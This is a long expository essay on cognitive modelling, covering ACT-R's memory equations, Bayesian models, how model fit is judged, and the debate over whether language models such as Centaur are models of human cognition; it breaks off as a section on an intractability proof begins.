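An experiment with infants shows how much a dynamical theory can explain about behavior toward hidden objects. Jean Piaget had found that infants of about nine months who have repeatedly found a toy at place A will often reach for A again after watching someone hide it at place B. He took this "A-not-B error" to show that they don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their actions. In *Knowing in the Context of Acting* (1999), Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues repeated the task without a toy,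 using only two lids in plain view. The experimenter drew attention to lid A several times, then to lid B, and the infants still tended to reach for A. Infants who sat for the A trials and were then stood up for the B trials mostly reached for B.

These results are hard to explain on Piaget's account, because no object was hidden and standing up should not improve an infant's concept of an object. In the model that Thelen and colleagues published in 2001, each possible reach has a level of activation. The cue at B raises the activation for reaching there, but this increase fades during the delay, while the memory of earlier reaches keeps favouring A. The model contains no statement about where a toy is, but it does need a trace of the cue after it has gone. Hutson would probably call that trace a representation, though Beer might not.

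Van Gelder was less opposed to representation than readers might infer from his governor example, and he thought the dynamical approach might change what researchers meant by the word. One of Hutson's examples is a 1987 study in which Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell. The activity was chaotic until the rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise, and then it settled into a repeating pattern particular to that smell. If these patterns are representations, a brain can have representations without anything like a sentence or a rule, at least for recognising a smell, which is a much simpler task than planning a garden.

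### Rejecting computation itself

Hutto, Myin and colleagues sum up the view these critics were attacking as "no cognition without computation". Newell and Simon could have accepted that motto, and so could most connectionists. Wheeler rejected it and thought of cognition as the continuous change of a system that does not compute. His "traditionalists" included most connectionists as well as defenders of symbols.

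This put Wheeler further from AI than the cognitive modellers were, because he doubted that any program could explain human thought, however well it matched the data. He could still use a computer to work out what a set of equations predicts, as meteorologists do.

Even so, researchers could reject AI's theory of the mind without leaving AI. Wheeler wrote his paper in a school of cognitive and computing sciences at Sussex. Brooks published *Intelligence Without Representation* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and he wanted mobile robots to become the foundation of AI research.

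## How a cognitive model is built and tested

Symbolic programs, neural networks and equations for finger movement have all served as cognitive models, because a cognitive model is defined by how researchers test it. They check whether it makes the same mistakes as people, slows down where people do, and improves with practice at about the same rate, whereas an AI program only has to do its task.

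Sutherland wanted models of people to reproduce human limitations. His example, in a 1973 comment reproduced by Chilton Computing, was short-term memory, which holds only about seven chunks of information. A chunk can be anything a person already knows as a unit, such as a word or a famous date. A program that models people must have about the same limit, while researchers in basic AI would treat the limit as "adventitious", or accidental.

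A theory can also meet the psychologist's standard and fail the engineer's. Fitts's law, from 1954, gives the time a person needs to move a pointer to a target:

time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and researchers estimate a and b from data. Doubling the distance adds b to the time, however far away the target was at first. The law predicts these times accurately but, as Rosenbloom and Forbus point out, does not provide a way to move a pointer.

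A model that accurately predicts how long people take on a task may still not do the task the way they do. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science* (2013), Davies and Francis use psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if its output matches the person's, and strongly equivalent if it also goes through the same steps. They argue that a correlation between a model's results and experimental results establishes only weak equivalence, and that strong equivalence needs separate experiments.

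Suppose people have to say whether a name is on a list they have memorised. One program compares the name with each entry in turn, and another goes straight to where the name would be. Both always answer correctly, so their answers can't show which is the better model. If people take longer with longer lists, that favours the first program. But a third program might compare the name with every entry at once and run more slowly as the list grows. To separate the first program from the third, a researcher needs another measurement, such as whether people find names near the top of the list sooner. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud for the same reason, since GPS was supposed to match the steps people took.

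### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, offered a way to sort claims like these in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought that anyone who wants to understand a system that processes information has to explain it at three levels:

- The computational level concerns what the system works out, and why that is the right thing to work out. A shop's till adds up prices, and addition is right for the job partly because the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods.
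- The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its information and what procedure it follows. The till might store decimal digits and carry, or use binary numbers.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which could be gears, transistors or neurons.

Two people who add 47 and 38, one by carrying and the other by rounding 38 up to 40, match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Strong equivalence is a match at the algorithmic level. Some cognitive models make no claim about the procedure and describe only what a person ought to conclude from the evidence.

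### How ACT-R models a memory

ACT-R (adaptive control of thought–rational), John Anderson's cognitive architecture, works mostly at the algorithmic level. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules that work in parallel. One identifies objects in view, one controls the hands, one keeps track of the current goal, and one retrieves facts from memory. Each module passes on its results only through a buffer, a small store that holds a single chunk. Production rules respond to what is in the buffers. Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

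To predict what someone will do in a particular task, a researcher has to give the architecture facts and rules for that task, such as "3 + 4 = 7" or a rule for pressing a key when a light comes on. The architecture then determines how long each step takes and how often it fails.

Every chunk in memory has an activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it. Leaving out the effect of context, the equation is:

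B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … )

Each t is the time since one of the uses, and d is the decay rate, which modellers nearly always set at 0.5. For example, someone might have used a phone extension 10, 50 and 100 seconds ago.

1. The three uses contribute 10^−0.5 = 0.316, 50^−0.5 = 0.141 and 100^−0.5 = 0.100. The latest use counts for more than the other two together.
2. The sum is 0.558, and its natural logarithm gives an activation of about −0.58.
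3. The person recalls the extension only if its activation is above a threshold. Activation varies randomly from moment to moment, so ACT-R gives a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − threshold)/s)), where s is the amount of noise. With a threshold of −1 and s at 0.4, the probability is about 0.74.
4. If recall succeeds, it takes F × e^−B seconds. With the latency factor F at 1 second, that is about 1.8 seconds.

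If the person doesn't use the extension for another 100 seconds, its activation falls to about −1.40, the chance of recall drops to 27%, and a successful recall takes about 4 seconds. An ordinary database would serve the user better because it would return the number at the same speed every time, but for the same reason it would not work as a theory of memory.

The value of F here is only for illustration. Anderson and his colleagues found that across many models F was close to 0.35 × e^threshold. With a threshold of −1, the first recall would then take about 0.23 seconds. Such regularities matter because the threshold and F have varied a good deal between models, and a modeller who can set both freely can fit a wide range of results.

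The activation equation came from a study of the environment. Anderson and Lael Schooler studied in 1991 how well an item's past occurrences predict when someone will need it again, and found that the equation tracked the odds of its being needed. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible policy for a memory that can't keep everything equally ready. This gives ACT-R an answer to Marr's question of why memory works as it does, as well as a procedure for how it works.

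ACT-R also sometimes chooses the worse of two rules, which an engineer would avoid. In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one button lit up on 90% of trials. A program that always picked that button would be right 90% of the time, while a person who picks it on 80% of trials is right only 74% of the time. In ACT-R, each button has a rule, and the better rule gains strength as it succeeds. But the strengths are noisy, so the model still sometimes picks the worse button. Anderson and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's over four blocks of trials to see whether it learned at the same rate.

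### Testing ACT-R against experiments

A complete model calculates how long a task takes by adding up the times of many small steps. *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) prints the record of a trial in which the model has to recognise a sentence about a lawyer and a store. At 0.570 seconds, a rule starts a search for a matching memory. The two words give the memory an activation of 0.907, and retrieving it takes 0.254 seconds. Another rule takes 0.050 seconds to choose the answer "yes", and the simulated finger strikes the key at 1.084 seconds. A researcher can compare this final time with the time a person takes.

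Anderson and colleagues made such a comparison with an experiment that Peter Pirolli and Anderson had published in 1985. For ten days, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some characters and places appeared in only one sentence, and others in three. In ACT-R, a word helps to activate each fact it belongs to, but it helps less when it belongs to more facts. If both the character and the place appear in three sentences, activation is lower by two-thirds of ln 3, or 0.73, and retrieval takes about twice as long. Practice raises activation by half the logarithm of the number of presentations, so four times as much practice halves the retrieval time.

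People behaved much as the model predicted. They were slower when a character or place appeared in more sentences, and after enough practice they recognised the harder sentences faster than they had first recognised the easier ones. The gap between the two shrank but was still substantial after ten days. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers from the data: 597 milliseconds for reading the words and pressing the key, and 890 milliseconds for F. The predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986.

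Adjusting those two numbers could not have raised the correlation, because they only shift and stretch the predicted times. Earlier work had already fixed the settings that determined the shape of the curves. But a correlation also ignores errors that shift or stretch the times. A model that took exactly twice as long as people in every condition would correlate perfectly with them, so researchers usually report the average size of the error as well. The experiment was also nearly twenty years old, and Anderson had helped run it, so the comparison shows that ACT-R could explain a known result but doesn't show that it could predict a new one.

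The activation sum was harder to fit to longer delays. In *Practice and Retention* (1999), Anderson, Fincham and Douglass tested it on people who learned facts such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. Some people had as many as 240 trials, spread over up to 400 days. The sum fitted well when the researchers assumed that psychological time slows down after a session ends. In a four-day experiment with 32 rounds of practice a day, the gap until the next day aged a memory by only about as much as 9.6 rounds of practice. They suggested that forgetting may depend more on how many other things happen in between than on how much time passes.

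An earlier study had suggested the same assumption, and the researchers went on to test it with delays of a week, a month and longer, so it was more than a convenient repair. The assumption also explained why people start each day slowly and recover within a few trials. The most recent uses of a memory contribute most to its activation, and in the morning there are no recent uses. A smooth learning curve fitted the data from the four days nearly as well overall, but did not capture these slow starts.

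ACT-R made a riskier prediction about doing two tasks at once. In a 1997 study by Eric Schumacher and colleagues, people pressed a key to indicate where something appeared on a screen and identified the pitch of a tone aloud. The tasks took 279 and 445 milliseconds when done separately and 283 and 456 when done together, so doing both caused almost no delay. The ACT-R model produced nearly the same result, because the two tasks need a production rule at different moments.

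Since only one rule can act at a time, ACT-R implies that two well-practised tasks will sometimes delay each other, by 50 milliseconds at most. Later researchers put the likely worst case at 20 to 40 milliseconds. A delay of 150 milliseconds would have been hard for the theory to explain. No delay at all would have been awkward too, but Anderson and colleagues already thought they might have to add direct connections between modules that bypass the rules, which could have explained the result.

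These tests require everyone to know exactly what the theory is, which can be difficult. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), written from an outsider's point of view, found that the literature defined the decay rate in several ways and that one version of the formula, taken literally, would produce a complex number. A reader of the papers may therefore not know which definition a running program uses.

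### Bayesian models and the number game

Bayesian models usually begin at Marr's computational level. They treat a person as weighing possible explanations, and use the rules of probability to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change the person's mind. In a standard example, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule and judge which other numbers also fit.

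Suppose there are only three possible rules. The modeller gives each a prior probability, meaning its probability before any evidence. If each example is a random draw from the numbers that fit the rule, the chance of drawing 16 is 1/50 under "even numbers", since there are 50 of them, and 1/6 under "powers of two", since there are six from 2 to 64. Multiplying each rule's prior by this chance gives 0.0160 for even numbers, 0.0060 for multiples of four and 0.0083 for powers of two. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the rules' new probabilities.

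| Rule | How many numbers fit | Prior probability | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 80% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 5% | 27% | 99.7% |

After the first example, the model gives a 53% chance that 10 also fits, because only the first rule includes it. After four examples, the chance is 0.3%. The number 2 rules out multiples of four. All four examples are even, but drawing four powers of two in a row from 50 even numbers would be a strange coincidence. People in Tenenbaum's experiments also guessed widely after a single example, and kept almost entirely to powers of two after a set like this one. His own model considered many more rules, including ranges of neighbouring numbers.

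The model explains how people can learn a rule from so few examples, all of them positive. It doesn't imply that people multiply fractions in their heads, so even a perfect match with their judgments would show only weak equivalence.

The model's conclusions also depend heavily on the modeller's choices. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so it makes the same four examples about twice as probable as "powers of two" does. The model still rates "powers of two" as the more probable rule only if the modeller has given the rule with the exception a low prior. If the modeller had given "powers of two" a prior of 0.01% instead of 5%, the model would still rate "even numbers" as more probable after all four examples.

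Matt Jones and Bradley Love developed this into a general objection in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They called such models "significantly unconstrained" because modellers ignored most of the evidence about how people carry out a task and rarely checked their assumptions about the environment by measuring it. They also complained that researchers seldom compared several Bayesian models of the same task. They wanted modellers to keep the approach but combine it with theories of how the mind represents information and draws conclusions from it.

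The main reply, *The imaginary fundamentalists*, came from Chater, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues. They accepted that the criticism would be right if anyone held the position it described, but denied that anyone did. They said that Bayesian researchers cared a great deal about algorithms, paid attention to the environment when data were available, and compared models rigorously. Holyoak and Lu (2011), in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition*, pointed to research on how people learn cause and effect, which had progressed largely through testing alternative Bayesian models against each other. Another commentary, *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), called only for researchers to hold Bayesian models to the same empirical standards as other models.

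Research on causes shows that some researchers do compare models, which is consistent with Jones and Love's claim that such comparisons are rare. The replies also leave the problem of priors unsolved. A modeller who chooses priors after seeing people's answers can make a model fit many different answers, even if the field as a whole cares about algorithms. Anderson and Schooler's model is better grounded because they measured how often things recur before using the result to explain memory. Jones and Love (2011) answered the commentators in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, where they again asked researchers to separate advances in mathematical technique from advances in psychological theory.

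### How much a good fit proves

Most models have parameters, which are numbers the researcher can adjust, such as the decay rate or the threshold. Fitting a model means finding the values that bring it closest to the data. One measure of closeness is likelihood, the probability the model gives to what people did. Suppose a model gives someone a 0.74 chance of recalling each of three items, and the person recalls two and forgets one. The likelihood is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.142. A recall probability of two-thirds would raise the likelihood to 0.148, the highest possible value, so a researcher would adjust the threshold until the model gave that recall probability.

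In *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue that users of ACT-R have fallen behind other modellers in how they fit and evaluate models. None of the 15 ACT-R journal papers they reviewed from the previous two years used likelihood. The usual measures were correlations and squared errors, which treat every data point as equally reliable, so one very slow response, perhaps from a distracted participant, can distort the whole fit.

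They also show that a model can match a person's average behavior and still be wrong about that person. In one example, people guessed whether a hidden number was above or below 5, and won or lost money. An ACT-R model recalled an earlier guess, repeated it if it had won, and switched if it hadn't. With the right parameters, the model repeated guesses about as often overall as one participant did. But that participant was more likely to repeat a guess after losing than after winning. Refitting the model to both figures raised the likelihood only from 0.007 to 0.028. Changing the decay rate and the noise could not correct the model's strategy, which was wrong for this participant.

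Adding parameters to a model nearly always improves its fit, even when they capture only chance variation. One way researchers guard against this is to fit the model to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. A model that fits chance patterns in the first part will do badly on the second. Researchers used this method to compare Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in experiments, with older cognitive models.

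Researchers can also make a model pay for each parameter. Two common scores, for which lower is better, are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. Suppose there are 100 observations. A model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −60, and one with five parameters has −56, which is a better fit. AIC is 124 for the smaller model and 122 for the larger, which favors the larger one, but BIC is about 129 and 135, which favors the smaller. The researcher still has to decide how heavily to penalize an extra parameter.

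Counting parameters also misses part of the problem. The priors in the number game may not count as parameters if the modeller sets them by hand, even though they affect the model's predictions just as parameters do. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler raised a more basic worry, arguing that a close fit is not by itself a reason to believe a theory. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether they were ever likely. For example, a theory that people remember less after a longer delay will fit almost any memory experiment, but the fit is weak support for the theory because nobody expects the opposite.

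Their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* argues that a good fit supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed to fit. They accepted Kepler's work on the planets as a good example because it was clear which observations would have contradicted it. By this standard, ACT-R's limit of 50 milliseconds on the delay between two tasks is better evidence than its correlation of 0.986 with the sentence data. Many theories could predict that people get faster with practice and slower when they have more to remember, and any of them would have correlated fairly highly with those data.

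### Whether AI work needs human data

Some researchers think the demand for a match with human data has gone too far. Davies and Francis complain that referees in cognitive science accept AI work only if it models people or animals and includes a statistical comparison. They make their case with a fable about a country where scholars build faster and faster cars. A student proposes a vehicle that can fly. Her committee asks whether it will be faster than existing cars or grip the road better. When she says no, one member can't see how she could show that she had contributed anything.

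Davies and Francis also have practical objections to requiring every model to fit numerical data. Planning and dreaming are hard to measure, so the requirement steers researchers towards tasks that suit a laboratory. Modellers who run their own experiments have less time for the model, and computer science departments may regard the experiments as wasted effort when hiring. Modellers who use other people's data are limited to what the experimenters chose to record and publish. They also point out that strict rules would have excluded some of the field's classics, such as Ross Quillian's 1968 work on semantic networks. It was AI work, and psychologists later built an influential theory of human memory on it.

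Davies and Francis also suggest removing one part of a program at a time to find out which parts its success depends on. They add that a program that does something no program has done before shows that its method can work, which has never been shown for many theories stated only in words. This proves less than the fable suggests, though, because people may use a different method. An aeroplane shows that flight is possible with fixed wings and an engine, but someone who wants to know how sparrows fly still has to watch sparrows. Davies and Francis largely accept this, since they want such a program to produce predictions that others can test on people.

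They divide AI into "engineering AI", which ignores natural minds, and "psychological AI", which models them, and say that people often call the second kind "cognitive modelling" when it includes a quantitative comparison with experiments. In *GOFAI*, Boden (2014) draws nearly the same line between "technological" and "psychological" AI, and offers "computational psychology" as another name for the latter. All three writers treat a psychologist's model as a kind of AI. A researcher who calls it a cognitive model may be telling readers what evidence to expect, without objecting to AI.

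Rosenbloom and Forbus wrote when AI's share of submissions to *Cognitive Science* had fallen by more than half. They wanted to add a test from AI. If a theory is about how to do a task, a machine should be able to use the theory to do it. Many cognitive models fail this test because they predict how long someone will take to solve a problem but not the solution. They also listed ways to judge a theory before anyone has human data, including its simplicity, the range of things it explains, and agreement among researchers. They admitted some are weaker than an experiment. Agreement is surely the weakest, since a whole field can agree on a mistake.

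A model can meet both standards, performing a task and matching human data. ACT-R must recognise the sentence about the hippie in order to match the time people take to recognise it. Fitts's law, by contrast, predicts how long a pointing movement takes but does not perform the movement. Requiring human data for every published model would exclude useful programs, but without such data referees cannot tell which programs work as people do.

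### Cognitive architectures in the mid-2020s

Among models, architectures come closest to meeting both standards, and researchers still use the older ones. Stocco and colleagues report about 1,000 scientific publications on ACT-R and call it the most widely used architecture in psychology. Modellers increasingly fit it to one person at a time, and some call the result a "cognitive twin".

In 2004, ACT-R chose between rules by estimating each one's chance of success and the effort it would take. The later version that Stocco and colleagues describe updates a rule's value according to the rewards that follow its use, using a formula like those in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. So modellers have continued to borrow from AI, while testing the resulting models against human behaviour.

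The main architectures have also become more alike. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) reports that in both, a fact in long-term memory can influence reasoning only after the system has retrieved it into working memory. Neither architecture deletes old facts from long-term memory, although a fact whose activation has fallen low enough can never be retrieved again. In 2017, Rosenbloom helped to write a "Common Model of Cognition", which sets out what researchers agree a humanlike mind needs. Stocco and others used it in 2018 to predict how brain regions influence one another, and its predictions matched brain scans better than those of traditional approaches. This is some evidence that researchers agree on the model for reasons beyond habit.

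*Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026), a review of memory models, argues that ACT-R's rules are not what most people mean by procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. It also finds that ACT-R doesn't explain bottom-up learning, in which a skill comes before any explicit rule. These criticisms are close to Dreyfus's objection about know-how, which applies equally to a symbolic model that psychologists have tested carefully.

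Engineers also use the memory equations. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) uses ACT-R's activation equation to estimate how relevant an item is to a user from how often and how recently the user has come across it. Psychologists tested this equation on sentences about hippies and parks. It is now part of a system that has to be useful, and the system's designers can keep or drop it without deciding whether it is true of human memory.

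## Whether large language models are models of the mind

Engineers have put ACT-R's memory equation into recommendation systems, and some psychologists now use large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, as models of how people think.

Calling a large language model a model of the mind can mean three things. Suppose a language model has read a child's last twenty sums and predicts that the child will answer 75 to 47 + 38. If the child does, the model is a good predictor of behaviour. If the model learned to add just by reading, it also shows that text contains enough information to learn addition. And if it adds the units, carries 1 and then adds the tens, its mechanism resembles that of a child who carries digits. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model needs only a record of a child who keeps forgetting to carry to predict 75.

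*Language models and psychological sciences*, a 2023 article, moves from the models' human-like performance on a wide variety of tasks to their potential to explain an unprecedented range of cognitive processes. Good performance supports that potential only if the models get their results in something like the way humans do.

### What a network can learn from text

Linguists have long argued over how much of language children are born knowing. Language models can't settle that question, but researchers can use them to test claims about what a network can learn. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in *The New York Times* that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. Pinker and Prince had made a similar complaint about the past-tense network, which could have learned to reverse the sounds of every verb.

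In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn human ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled words and others with rules that depended on counting words. The model learned ordinary English more easily. This counts against Chomsky's claim, but it doesn't show that children learn the way the model does. Large models are typically trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears.

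Experiments like this matter because a surprising number of the well-known objections to language models come down to the claim that the networks can't learn enough from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy (2026) found this in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, which sorted the objections by the kind of limit involved. Other skeptics think that no computer could produce human-level language, that it would take too long, or that the networks can't represent what they would need.

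### How Centaur predicts people's choices

The most ambitious attempt at prediction is Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B with further training on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychological experiments written out as ordinary text. The collection covers about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. In one task, a participant learns which trees grow well in which of two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed.

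The researchers did not change Llama's own parameters but added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They adjusted these to make the participants' choices more probable, ignoring how well the model predicted the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from the research literature, each designed for particular tasks. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%.

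| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

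Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also predicted people's response times more accurately than those models did.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. The gambling task had three options, but the older model used parameters from a task with two. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving all three options equal probability. Still, Centaur was clearly better than the older models at predicting people who were not in the training data.

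Centaur's range of tasks is also new. A researcher who uses ACT-R has to write facts and rules for each task, but Centaur needs only the instructions and the record of the task so far. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

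Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading sentences, the advantage over Llama was tiny and did not reach statistical significance in any single layer of the network. Even the better result shows only that Centaur's activity carries information that is also present in the brain, and the two may process that information differently.

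The lead researchers' own institute, Helmholtz Munich, therefore went well beyond the evidence when it titled its page *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The Centaur paper is more careful, and ends by describing the translation of the model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

### Tests with the instructions removed

If Centaur predicts choices by working through the task, it should do badly when it lacks the information to identify the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. But it might have inferred the task from what remained.

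Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the description of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving a bare list of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after.

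Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when it had only the key presses, and on all four when the instructions were missing or misleading. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

The bare list of key presses is the most convincing of these tests, because a model that predicts well without any information about the trees or the gardens can't be reasoning about them. The order to output J is less convincing. Centaur was meant to predict what a person did, and the text went on to show that person pressing other keys too. A reader would conclude that the person was ignoring the order and predict accordingly. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using the context to some extent.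 Liu and Ding acknowledged this and did not reject the general approach.

### Predicting a choice and producing behaviour

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often until round 50, when the odds switch. The player notices and changes machines in round 56. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the same model plays the game, it will stay with one machine for all 100 rounds.

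Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on three tasks, both by having it predict choices and by having it play for itself. In a game like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played for itself it adapted less clearly to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, not from people, though people and animals do reliably change machines within several rounds.

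The second task measured exploration. People are more willing to try the option they know less about when they know they have six free choices left rather than one. Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement, since average scores can match even when the patterns of choices behind them differ.

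The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. The player has to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and produced choices more like theirs.

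These results are more damaging than those from the altered instructions, because Binz and colleagues had called this kind of simulation a much stronger test than prediction. They had run it on three tasks and reported that Centaur passed. Namazova and colleagues thanked Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate the model, but still judged it neither a reliable substitute for participants nor an accurate model of cognition. They called it a significant step towards predicting behaviour.

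### Human limits and explanation

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's limits and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, *Science*). Recalling 256 digits would please an engineer, but a psychologist has to count it as an error under Sutherland's standard that a model of people should share their limits.

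In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praised Psych-101 as a resource but complained that nobody had given Centaur severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it didn't work as people do. Bowers had already made this argument about networks that recognise images. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), many researchers assumed that networks which match human accuracy must recognise objects in a similar way, but Bowers and colleagues found remarkably weak evidence for this. Roberts and Pashler's rule about good fits also implies that models need severe tests.

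Some psychologists think the demand that models reproduce individual psychological effects misses what large networks are good for. Replying to Bowers's earlier criticism, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that such networks offer psychology a general framework for studying the overall landscape of mental representations without neglecting individual effects. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but a particular model still has to reproduce those effects.

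Bowers and colleagues also thought that Centaur would explain little even if it passed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the point more sharply, calling Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, and its method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not.

Binz and colleagues partly answered this objection in their original paper. Like participants who had to predict the moves of other people and of an artificial agent, Centaur did better with people's moves (64% accuracy) than with the agent's (35%). So the trained model is not equally good at predicting everything. But the objection concerns the method, and training Llama on the agent's moves might well produce a good predictor of the agent.

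*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms, though it calls Centaur's predictions remarkable. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur works across all domains. Binz and colleagues had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decisions, that its participants are disproportionately Western, and that it leaves out any experiment they couldn't express in words.

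### Language models as research tools

A model that explains nothing by itself can still help someone find an explanation. Binz and colleagues gave an example from an experiment where people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or not.

The researchers gave the data to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked how people were deciding. One suggestion was that people chose the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Its AIC was 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5, so there was still something to discover about how people chose.

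They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule about ties with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score improved to 71.7. The new formula is short and easy to read, and it predicted as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers seem to have refined and compared the formulas on the same participants, so the new formula still needs to be tested on other people.

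Used this way, Centaur estimates how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the formula serves as the theory, so researchers don't have to believe that Centaur thinks like a person. Most of the criticisms above don't undermine this use, though a pattern that Centaur picks up from repeated key presses could misdirect a researcher's search.

Researchers who work this way are comfortable with the name AI. Binz's institute is the Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the phrase "foundation model" in the title of the Centaur paper comes from AI. Namazova and colleagues criticize Centaur but also want a simulated participant, which they compare to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A good enough simulator would let psychologists test an experiment before recruiting anyone.

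In *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) describe a similar enthusiasm among social and behavioural scientists, who use AI agents to simulate groups, collect data and take part in experiments with people. They argue that ideas have moved in both directions between AI and these fields since the 1950s, and they want to correct the impression that AI arrived from outside. Simon is one of their main examples. They also write that researchers now have "strong AI" agents, meaning agents that can apparently take almost any human role in a study, whereas Searle used the term for a machine with a mind.

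### The proof that learning a mind from data is intractable

Other cognitive scientists think it is a mistake to treat large language models as models of the mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues base their case on a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that training a system on examples of human behaviour until it behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

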